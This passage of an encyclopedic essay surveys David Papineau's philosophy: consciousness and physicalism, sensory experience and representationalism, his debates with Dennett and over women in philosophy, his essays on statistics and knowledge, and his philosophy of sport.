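Suppose researchers find a process that occurs in people's brains exactly when they report pain. It has a certain chemistry and a certain structure, meaning the way its parts affect one another. To find out which of these is pain, the researchers would need a case of one without the other. Papineau imagines such a case, a "silicon doppelganger" with our structure but different chemistry. If they prick it and ask whether it hurts, it will say yes. But its structure guarantees that answer whether or not it feels pain, so the researchers still can't tell whether pain is the chemistry or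 the structure.

Papineau thinks our concept of pain, which we formed from human cases, is too vague to pick out either the chemistry or the structure. He doesn't conclude that the truth is hidden from us. He compares the concept to an Arctic people's word for whale oil. When a petroleum product that looked and worked the same first arrived, nothing in their earlier use of the word settled whether it covered the new product.

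He says the same about the concept of consciousness in general, and about animals such as cats and octopuses. The octopus feels however it feels, but it may be indefinite whether that is enough like our experience to count as conscious. Papineau thinks the intuition of distinctness also explains why many people insist that a creature must be either conscious or not. In 2020 he compared conscious states to events on the television news, which happen to have attracted the cameras but don't glow with any special light.

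Blackmore doubted that any of this would discourage scientists who study consciousness, but it matters more for ethics. *Materialism and the moral status of animals* argues that on this kind of physicalism, "conscious" could refer either to a property of neurons that only mammals have or to a much more widespread kind of functioning. If nothing settles which of these it refers to, it is unclear how much moral priority the interests of birds, fish and insects deserve.

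In his letter, Chalmers also asked whether it feels like anything to be a computer. The 2002 book implies that this may have no definite answer, since even a silicon copy of a human being is a borderline case. Papineau has since discussed AI in interviews, including Closer To Truth's *David Papineau on Consciousness, Physics, & the Mind-Body Problem* (2024), which covers whether AI can be conscious, and Majid D. Beni's *David Papineau on AI and Agency*. The reading list for Beni's interview includes Papineau's unfinished paper "Consciousness is Not the Key to Moral Standing".

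### How many colours can we see?

Papineau turned to the details of sensory experience later, telling Marshall in 2013 that colour was a new topic for him. People can tell apart something like ten million coloured surfaces seen side by side. The usual conclusion is that we can have ten million different responses to single surfaces. Papineau thinks we have far fewer, because the brain can detect a difference between two surfaces without first registering the exact colour of each. He thinks we need to settle this by finding out what information the relevant brain mechanisms contain, because introspection can't.

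### Against representationalism

*The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* (2021) is about the nature of sensory experiences, such as seeing a yellow lemon. Naïve realists think the experience consists partly of the lemon itself. Papineau objects that we can see events that happened long ago, such as a distant star exploding, and that the similarity between two experiences seems to depend more on the brain than on the objects.

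His main target is representationalism, the view that what an experience is like consists in what it represents. It appeals to many philosophers who, like him, explain representation in naturalistic terms. But they usually think that a brain state represents whatever it is suitably connected to in the outside world. So if the state that lemons now produce had been connected to something blue, having it would have felt different, even with nothing changed inside the head. Papineau finds this odd. His central argument, as he puts it in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne* (2023), is short:

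1. Having a conscious sensory property is a concrete fact, with causes and effects.
2. Having a representational property is an abstract fact, which can't be a cause or an effect.
3. So conscious sensory properties aren't representational properties.

Hallucination illustrates the second premise. Someone who hallucinates a lemon may have an experience just like seeing one. On the representationalist view, this person is related to yellowness as a pure property, though nothing nearby is yellow. Papineau can't see how a relation to such a property could make anyone's mouth water.

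Papineau thinks that experiences are qualitative states of a person, and that their nature doesn't involve anything outside that person. Other philosophers had argued that experience includes some "mental paint" in addition to what it represents. Papineau writes, "In my view, it's all paint," in his *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* (2023).

Papineau thinks experiences represent things because of how they happen to be connected with our surroundings. In his view, they represent in the same way as the sentence "Elvis once visited Paris", which represents a possible event, though the same marks could have meant something else or nothing. This fits his theory of representation. Swampman, a chance physical duplicate of a man, could have the same experiences as the original even if Swampman's represented nothing.

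Papineau also tries to explain why experience seems to reach out to the world. He argues that we are tempted to identify a lemon-like patch in our experience with the lemon itself, because the patch stays stable and doesn't move when we do, so it seems independent of us. But the two can't be the same thing, because the patch exists even in a hallucination, when there is no lemon.

The book also complicates his earlier account of phenomenal concepts. He now thinks we usually identify our experiences by the beliefs they incline us to form, such as the belief that something red is in front of us. When Mary first sees red, she therefore gains a new concept of the colour, and from that a new concept of the experience.

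### The symposium

In 2023 *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of Mind* published a discussion of the book. Alex Byrne, in *Papineau on Sensory Experience* (2023), called the book "a kind of looking-glass world where black is white". He objected to the claim that abstract facts can't be causes, arguing that if three explosions produce three noises, the number of explosions surely explains the number of noises. Papineau replied that the number three plays no causal role there, and that the cause is the concrete fact that there was one explosion, then another, then another, and no more.

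Adam Pautz argued that representational properties could be causes even if they were abstract, as long as physical facts grounded them. Papineau answered that science has found no other causes that consist of a relation to something abstract. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but by the same reasoning, what a belief represents couldn't cause anything either, and only the brain state that does the representing could.

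In *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience* (2021), Angela Mendelovici agreed with much of Papineau's book, but she thought he had missed a more basic kind of representation. Suppose a brain in a vat gets all its experiences from a computer, which is in its "yellow ball" state whenever the brain seems to see a yellow ball. If experiences represent whatever they are regularly connected with, the brain's experience is accurate. Yet the brain is surely wrong about its situation. Papineau shares this intuition but can't make sense of Mendelovici's explanation, which is that the real world fails to match the experience itself. He says that other naturalistic accounts of representation can deal with the case, but he doesn't choose one.

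Pautz's main objection, in *An Argument against Papineau's Qualitative View of Sensory Experience* (2023), is about space. He imagines watching a round orange move to the right. He thinks any account of what this experience is must mention roundness and moving to the right, just as any account of the Japanese flag must mention a circle.

Papineau replied that experiences don't have spatial properties, though it is natural to think they do. If a box looks further away than an orange, few people would say that the box part of the experience is itself further away. The moon looks bigger near the horizon than overhead, yet a coin held at arm's length that just covers it in one position also just covers it in the other, and the coin looks the same size both times. So the moon's apparent size can't simply be the size of a patch in the experience.

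But Pautz claims that the experience represents roundness by its very nature, not that it is itself round, and that nothing further explains how. Papineau calls this "a kind of magic" and says that his own view can explain everything that needs explaining, though it requires rejecting a small part of common sense. His view also gives him few words for describing what experiences are like. He says that someone looking at a lemon is "yellow*", a property of the person rather than the lemon. The name identifies the property by its usual cause but doesn't describe what having it is like, and Pautz's objection was that we can't describe what seeing the orange is like without mentioning its shape.

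## What has he written for general readers, and why about sport?

Papineau has reviewed books for almost as long as he has published them. *Reviews*, the selection on his website, runs from 1978 to April 2024, when he reviewed *On Giving Up* by the psychoanalyst Adam Phillips for the *Wall Street Journal*. He has reviewed most regularly for the *Times Literary Supplement* (TLS), a London weekly, where the listed reviews run from October 1980 to June 2023.

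Many of the reviews are of philosophers, including Paul Feyerabend, John Searle, Richard Rorty and, in 1996, David Chalmers. Between 1992 and 2004 he also reviewed popular science for the *New York Times Book Review*, on subjects including biodiversity, cloning and the 1918 flu. His review of Roger Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* was never published because *The Economist* didn't launch the supplement he had written it for.

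He also wrote regularly about South Africa, where he had lived until he was about twenty. In the late 1980s he reviewed books by Nadine Gordimer and Alan Paton and a play by Athol Fugard for the TLS, followed in 1990 by Rian Malan's memoir *My Traitor's Heart*. The last of these reviews on his list is of a book by Justin Cartwright, in 1996.

Papineau's first listed reviews of books about sport are from 1988, and cover a history of British sport and a guide to winning at cricket. Sport has made up a larger share of his reviews since he published his own book about it in 2017. Five of his seven listed reviews for the *Wall Street Journal* are of books about sport, fans or trash talk.

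### The exchange with Daniel Dennett

Papineau had reviewed the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's work three times before their public argument in 2017. The blog post *If it's not worth doing…* (2013) quotes a passage from his review of *Intuition Pumps* in which he defended Dennett against colleagues who thought he had sacrificed precision for popularity. He cited Dennett's impatience with "clever scholasticism" in academic philosophy. Papineau opened the review, titled *Clearing the Head*, with a materialism that Dennett could have accepted, on which everything from rainbows to human behaviour is a physical process.

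He was much harder on *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. His review, *Competence without comprehension*, is named after Dennett's phrase for abilities that organisms have without understanding them. According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, Dennett thinks such competence accounts for most of what people do to stay alive and everything bacteria and trees do.

Papineau objected mainly to three of Dennett's claims. Dennett held that consciousness is an illusion, no more real than the folders on a computer screen. He denied that animals understand why they act as they do; in his view, a zebra runs from a lion without grasping the point of running. He also thought that culture develops mostly by blind selection among memes, units of culture that spread from mind to mind, with little help from people working out how to get what they want. Papineau saw the same fault in all three claims.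 In a passage that the biologist Jerry Coyne quoted in *A philosophical catfight in the TLS* (2017), he called Dennett "constitutionally disinclined to give credit to the powers of the mind".

He also complained that Dennett presented these views as the findings of science. Papineau wrote that most cognitive scientists have no doubt that consciousness is real, and that most social scientists think advanced culture depends on people understanding means and ends. This is a fair reply to someone who says that science requires us to accept these views, though it doesn't refute Dennett, since a majority of scientists can be wrong.

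The TLS then printed two rounds of letters between Papineau and Dennett. On culture, Dennett's position was less extreme than the review suggests. According to a reader who commented on Coyne's post, he freely accepted in the exchange that some inventions are the work of intelligent designers, but claimed that others are not. In his example, Polynesian islanders copied the canoes that came back from sea, and so improved the design without needing to know what made a boat seaworthy. Another reader defended him on zebras, arguing that a zebra may know it is running from a lion but doesn't know how running helps its genes. That is surely true, but Papineau could accept it, since people who run from lions aren't usually thinking about their genes either.

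The argument about consciousness is more puzzling, because both men thought people are entirely physical. Dennett explained what he meant by "illusion" in a 2018 exchange with Galen Strawson, quoted in the forum thread *What is Dennett's point against Strawson?* He denied that people are directly acquainted with special inner properties, which philosophers call qualia, and called the belief in them "a philosopher's illusion". He still accepted that people have experiences in some sense.

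Papineau agrees that people have a false impression of consciousness, since he thinks the intuition of distinctness misleads nearly everyone. But he holds that they are mistaken only about what pain is, and that pain itself is a real state of the brain. He also doubted Dennett's explanation of the illusion. Philosophy Talk's *Dennett vs. Papineau on Consciousness* summarises Dennett's view as being that using language forces us to keep track of our own thoughts. Papineau replied that this left out conscious animals and didn't explain why we would take those thoughts to be something beyond the material world.

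Seven years later, he treated the difference as less important. In a 2024 paper, Papineau and Christopher Brown argued that illusionists and physicalists like Papineau agree about what exists and disagree only about how to make the vague word "conscious" precise. They advised both sides to stop looking for arguments that would settle the matter. If they are right, much of the 2017 dispute was about how to define a word. Evidence could, however, help to answer the questions about zebras and canoes.

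### Why are there so few women in philosophy?

In July 2015 Papineau reviewed *Women in Philosophy: What Needs to Change?*, a collection edited by Katrina Hutchison and Fiona Jenkins, for the TLS, which put the question on its cover. The blog post *The Dearth of Women in Philosophy* (2015) reproduces the opening of his review. Women held 25% of posts in British philosophy departments and 21% in American ones, while English and history had largely closed the gender gap.

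Papineau argued that how bad the shortage of women in philosophy was depended on its cause. He had no doubt that prejudice had once kept women out. When he and other Cambridge students asked for coursework to replace exams in the late 1960s, a senior philosopher raised the "boyfriend problem": women might get clever boyfriends to write their essays. Another teacher told a friend of Papineau's that women were no good at philosophy, and she left for journalism. But he didn't think it obvious that discrimination explained the present shortage.

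His own suggestion started from research by Sarah-Jane Leslie and her colleagues, who had found that women are scarcer in subjects, such as philosophy and economics, whose members think success takes "brilliance". *On games brilliance and philosophy* (2015), a blogger's response, quotes Papineau's suggestion that "a yet further mechanism" might be the main reason. This was the tendency of both subjects towards scholasticism, or fussing over the technical details of established positions. He compared philosophy with snooker, where the former world champion Steve Davis had said that women rarely reach the top because they are less willing to devote themselves obsessively to "a complete waste of time". Papineau thought that perhaps many women could do academic philosophy perfectly well but didn't see the point.

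The TLS published letters from Kate Manne, Catherine Wilson, Paul Wallace and Amia Srinivasan about the review, and Papineau answered them in a letter on 7 August.

Papineau claimed that the imbalance does little harm to philosophy itself. He allowed that politicians, lawyers and doctors often need to know about the problems of marginalised groups, but said that this had "no obvious application to philosophy". According to Jenkins in *Equality Diversity and Professional Philosophy*, Srinivasan replied that philosophers write about inequality, pornography and racial hate crimes, and might do it better if they knew something about being poor, female or non-white. This is a strong reply for moral and political philosophy, but it has less force for the philosophy of physics. Jenkins would extend it to epistemology, the theory of knowledge, where she thinks the leading journals neglect feminist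 work.

Jenkins also objected to the generalisation that men enjoy competition for its own sake while women need their work to matter. She acknowledged that Papineau wanted any bias removed on grounds of equality, and that his snooker comparison was partly a criticism of philosophy. But she thought philosophers' judgements of excellence followed social networks and status more closely than any independent measure of quality. Baggini, debating Mary Warnock in the *Observer*'s *Does philosophy have a problem with women?*, suspected that philosophers' faith in the neutrality of logic had made them complacent about bias.

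Papineau defended his explanation again that November at a festival run by *Philosophy Now*. According to a reader's letter in the magazine's *Letters*, he argued that implicit bias and a competitive culture can't explain the difference because other disciplines have them too. That doesn't follow, since philosophy might have more of both. Bias might also do more damage in a subject that prizes brilliance, if people are slower to see brilliance in women. Jenkins's rival explanation, that philosophy mostly didn't take up feminist scholarship while history, sociology and anthropology did, is just as specific to philosophy as Papineau's.

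Another difficulty is that, as Jenkins says, men and women study philosophy as undergraduates in fairly equal numbers, so many women evidently like the subject at first. Papineau could reply that students meet the scholastic kind of philosophy only later. That may be right, but he would need evidence about why women leave, which the comparison with snooker doesn't provide.

### Essays on knowledge and statistics

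Papineau's magazine and newspaper essays cover subjects as different as university admissions, medical trials and the footballer Mesut Özil's nationality. Two of the essays apply his interest in probability to practical questions.

In "Knowledge is Crude" (*Aeon*, 2019), Papineau argued that we would do better to stop caring about knowledge. Philosophers have long tried to say what turns a true belief into knowledge. He thinks the distinction between the two is left over from a more primitive way of thinking, and that we should care instead about how probable our evidence makes a belief.

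He thinks the concern with knowledge does harm in criminal courts. A standard example is a prison yard where 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard. Any given prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet no court would convict on that figure alone. A court might well convict on the word of an eyewitness who is right 95% of the time. The usual defence is that a witness, unlike a bare statistic, can give the jury knowledge. But courts that convict on the witness's word will punish five innocent people in every hundred, compared with one if they convict on the statistic.

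One reply is that courts also have to give people a reason to obey the law. A prisoner would face the same 99% statistic whether or not he joined the attack, so convicting on it would give nobody a reason to stay out. This is a good argument for the courts' practice, but it is about incentives, not knowledge, so Papineau could accept it without giving up his main point.

"Thomas Bayes and the Crisis in Science" (TLS, 2018) is about the discovery that many published findings, especially in psychology, disappear when other researchers repeat the experiments. Papineau blamed the standard test of statistical significance. Researchers usually call a result significant if there was less than a 5% chance of getting one at least as striking by luck alone. How likely the hypothesis is to be true also depends on how plausible it was beforehand, so a significant result does not mean that it is at least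 95% likely to be true.

Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which only 40 are true. If their experiments detect 80% of the true ones, they will get 32 correct positive results. They will also get about 48 false positives, which is 5% of the other 960. So 60% of their significant results will be wrong, even if nobody has cheated or made a mistake. Bayes's theorem is the rule for combining the evidence with the probability that a hypothesis was true before the test. It is hard to apply because scientists often disagree about that earlier probability, which is one reason many of them preferred a test that left it out.

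### Choking and the yips

Papineau began writing seriously about sport with "In the Zone" (2013), a paper for a Royal Institute of Philosophy volume on philosophy and sport. By January 2014 he had a blog, *More Important than That*, whose name recalls the football manager Bill Shankly's joke that football is more important than life and death. He had posted eight essays there by that May, and he published the book *Knowing the Score* in 2017.

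He thinks sport gives philosophers more than examples. It also raises problems of its own, some of which shed light on older ones. One problem about the mind comes from cricket. A fast bowler's delivery reaches the batter in under half a second, too fast for the batter to think about which shot to play. Yet cricketers all believe that a batter's state of mind makes a great difference.

Papineau argues that a batter consciously decides beforehand whether to defend or attack, and that this decision sets up the automatic reactions that will deal with the ball. The batter then has to keep the decision in mind. Thinking about the trophy or the crowd can break that focus, and Papineau understands choking as what happens when the reactions then no longer serve the plan.

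The yips are a different failure, in which a golfer who has holed thousands of short putts suddenly can't make one without a twitch. Papineau explains this with the idea of a basic action, something a person can do without thinking about how. For a good golfer, putting is a basic action. If the golfer starts thinking about wrists and elbows, the parts of the movement no longer run together as they did in practice. The yips mainly affect actions that players start in their own time, such as putting, bowling and throwing darts. A batter facing a fast ball has no time to think about the movement in this way.

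The distinction explains why "concentrate" and "don't think about it" can both be good advice. Players need to think about what they are doing but not about how their bodies do it. But psychologists often use "choking" for both failures, and many explain it as too much attention to movement, a problem Papineau would call the yips. Some golfers' twitches also seem to have a neurological cause, and better focus may not help those players.

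### Professional fouls and the law

A professional foul is a deliberate foul committed to gain an advantage, such as pulling down an attacker who is clear on goal. In a 2014 blog essay and then in the book, Papineau compared it with political obligation, the supposed duty of citizens to obey the law because it is the law.

Players don't regard every deliberate foul as cheating. They have an unwritten code that differs from the official rules. Footballers tolerate a good deal of shirt-pulling, which is against the rules. They also expect that if one team kicks the ball out so that an injured opponent can get treatment, the other team will give it back, though no rule requires this. Papineau concludes that what players owe one another depends on the code they share, and that breaking an official rule isn't wrong in itself.

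He thinks the same is true of the law. Theft is wrong because of what it does to the victim, and would still be wrong if it were legal. Driving slightly too fast on an empty road is illegal, but it is hard to say whom it wrongs. On this view, people often have good moral reasons to obey the law, but the fact that the law requires something isn't itself a moral reason to do it.

The comparison is a good argument against the idea that rules create duties by themselves, but it is less helpful when people disagree about the code. Footballers from different countries have different ideas about diving, so each side can sincerely accuse the other of cheating. Citizens disagree about much more than footballers do, and one purpose of law is to settle such disagreements without waiting for everyone to share a code. Papineau returned to players' conduct in the *New York Times* during the 2022 World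 Cup, with "Yes, World Cup Players Do Fall Over for No Reason".

### What makes sport worthwhile?

*Knowing the Score* got far more press attention than Papineau's academic books. He lists more than thirty reviews, interviews and extracts. Sports journalists also used his arguments. In the *Guardian*, Richard Williams cited his account of the yips, and Matthew Syed wrote columns for *The Times* on his discussions of sporting families and of whether immigrants should support their new country's team.

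Lincoln Allison reviewed Papineau's *Knowing the Score* for *Times Higher Education* and said it had little to do with the academic philosophy of sport. He wrote that the field had boomed in recent decades, "though you would not know this" from Papineau. He described the book as the work of a philosopher applying his skills to a subject he loves.

Papineau did challenge Bernard Suits, the field's best-known writer, two years later in "The Nature and Value of Sport" (2019). Suits had defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers could put the ball in the hole by hand, but they accept a rule requiring clubs because it creates a challenge worth meeting. Suits thought sports were games of this kind.

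Papineau accepts this account of games but not of sports. He argues that running, swimming and rowing are sports but not really games. He defines a sport as any activity whose central purpose is the exercise of physical skills, and thinks sport is worthwhile because developing and using those skills is good in itself. By this definition football is both a sport and a game, while bridge is only a game.

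A defender of Suits could answer that runners accept unnecessary obstacles too, since they aren't allowed to cut across the middle of the track. But people enjoyed running fast before anyone marked out a track, and Papineau's theory explains this better than Suits's does. His theory does less well with sports whose skills hardly exist apart from the rules. People needed to learn to spin a cricket ball only because cricket requires bowlers to get batters out.

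The theory also weakens his comparison of philosophy with snooker. Potting balls takes great physical skill, so his 2019 account implies that it is worth doing for its own sake and that Steve Davis was wrong to call it a waste of time. The same defence doesn't apply to scholastic philosophy, which doesn't depend on physical skill.
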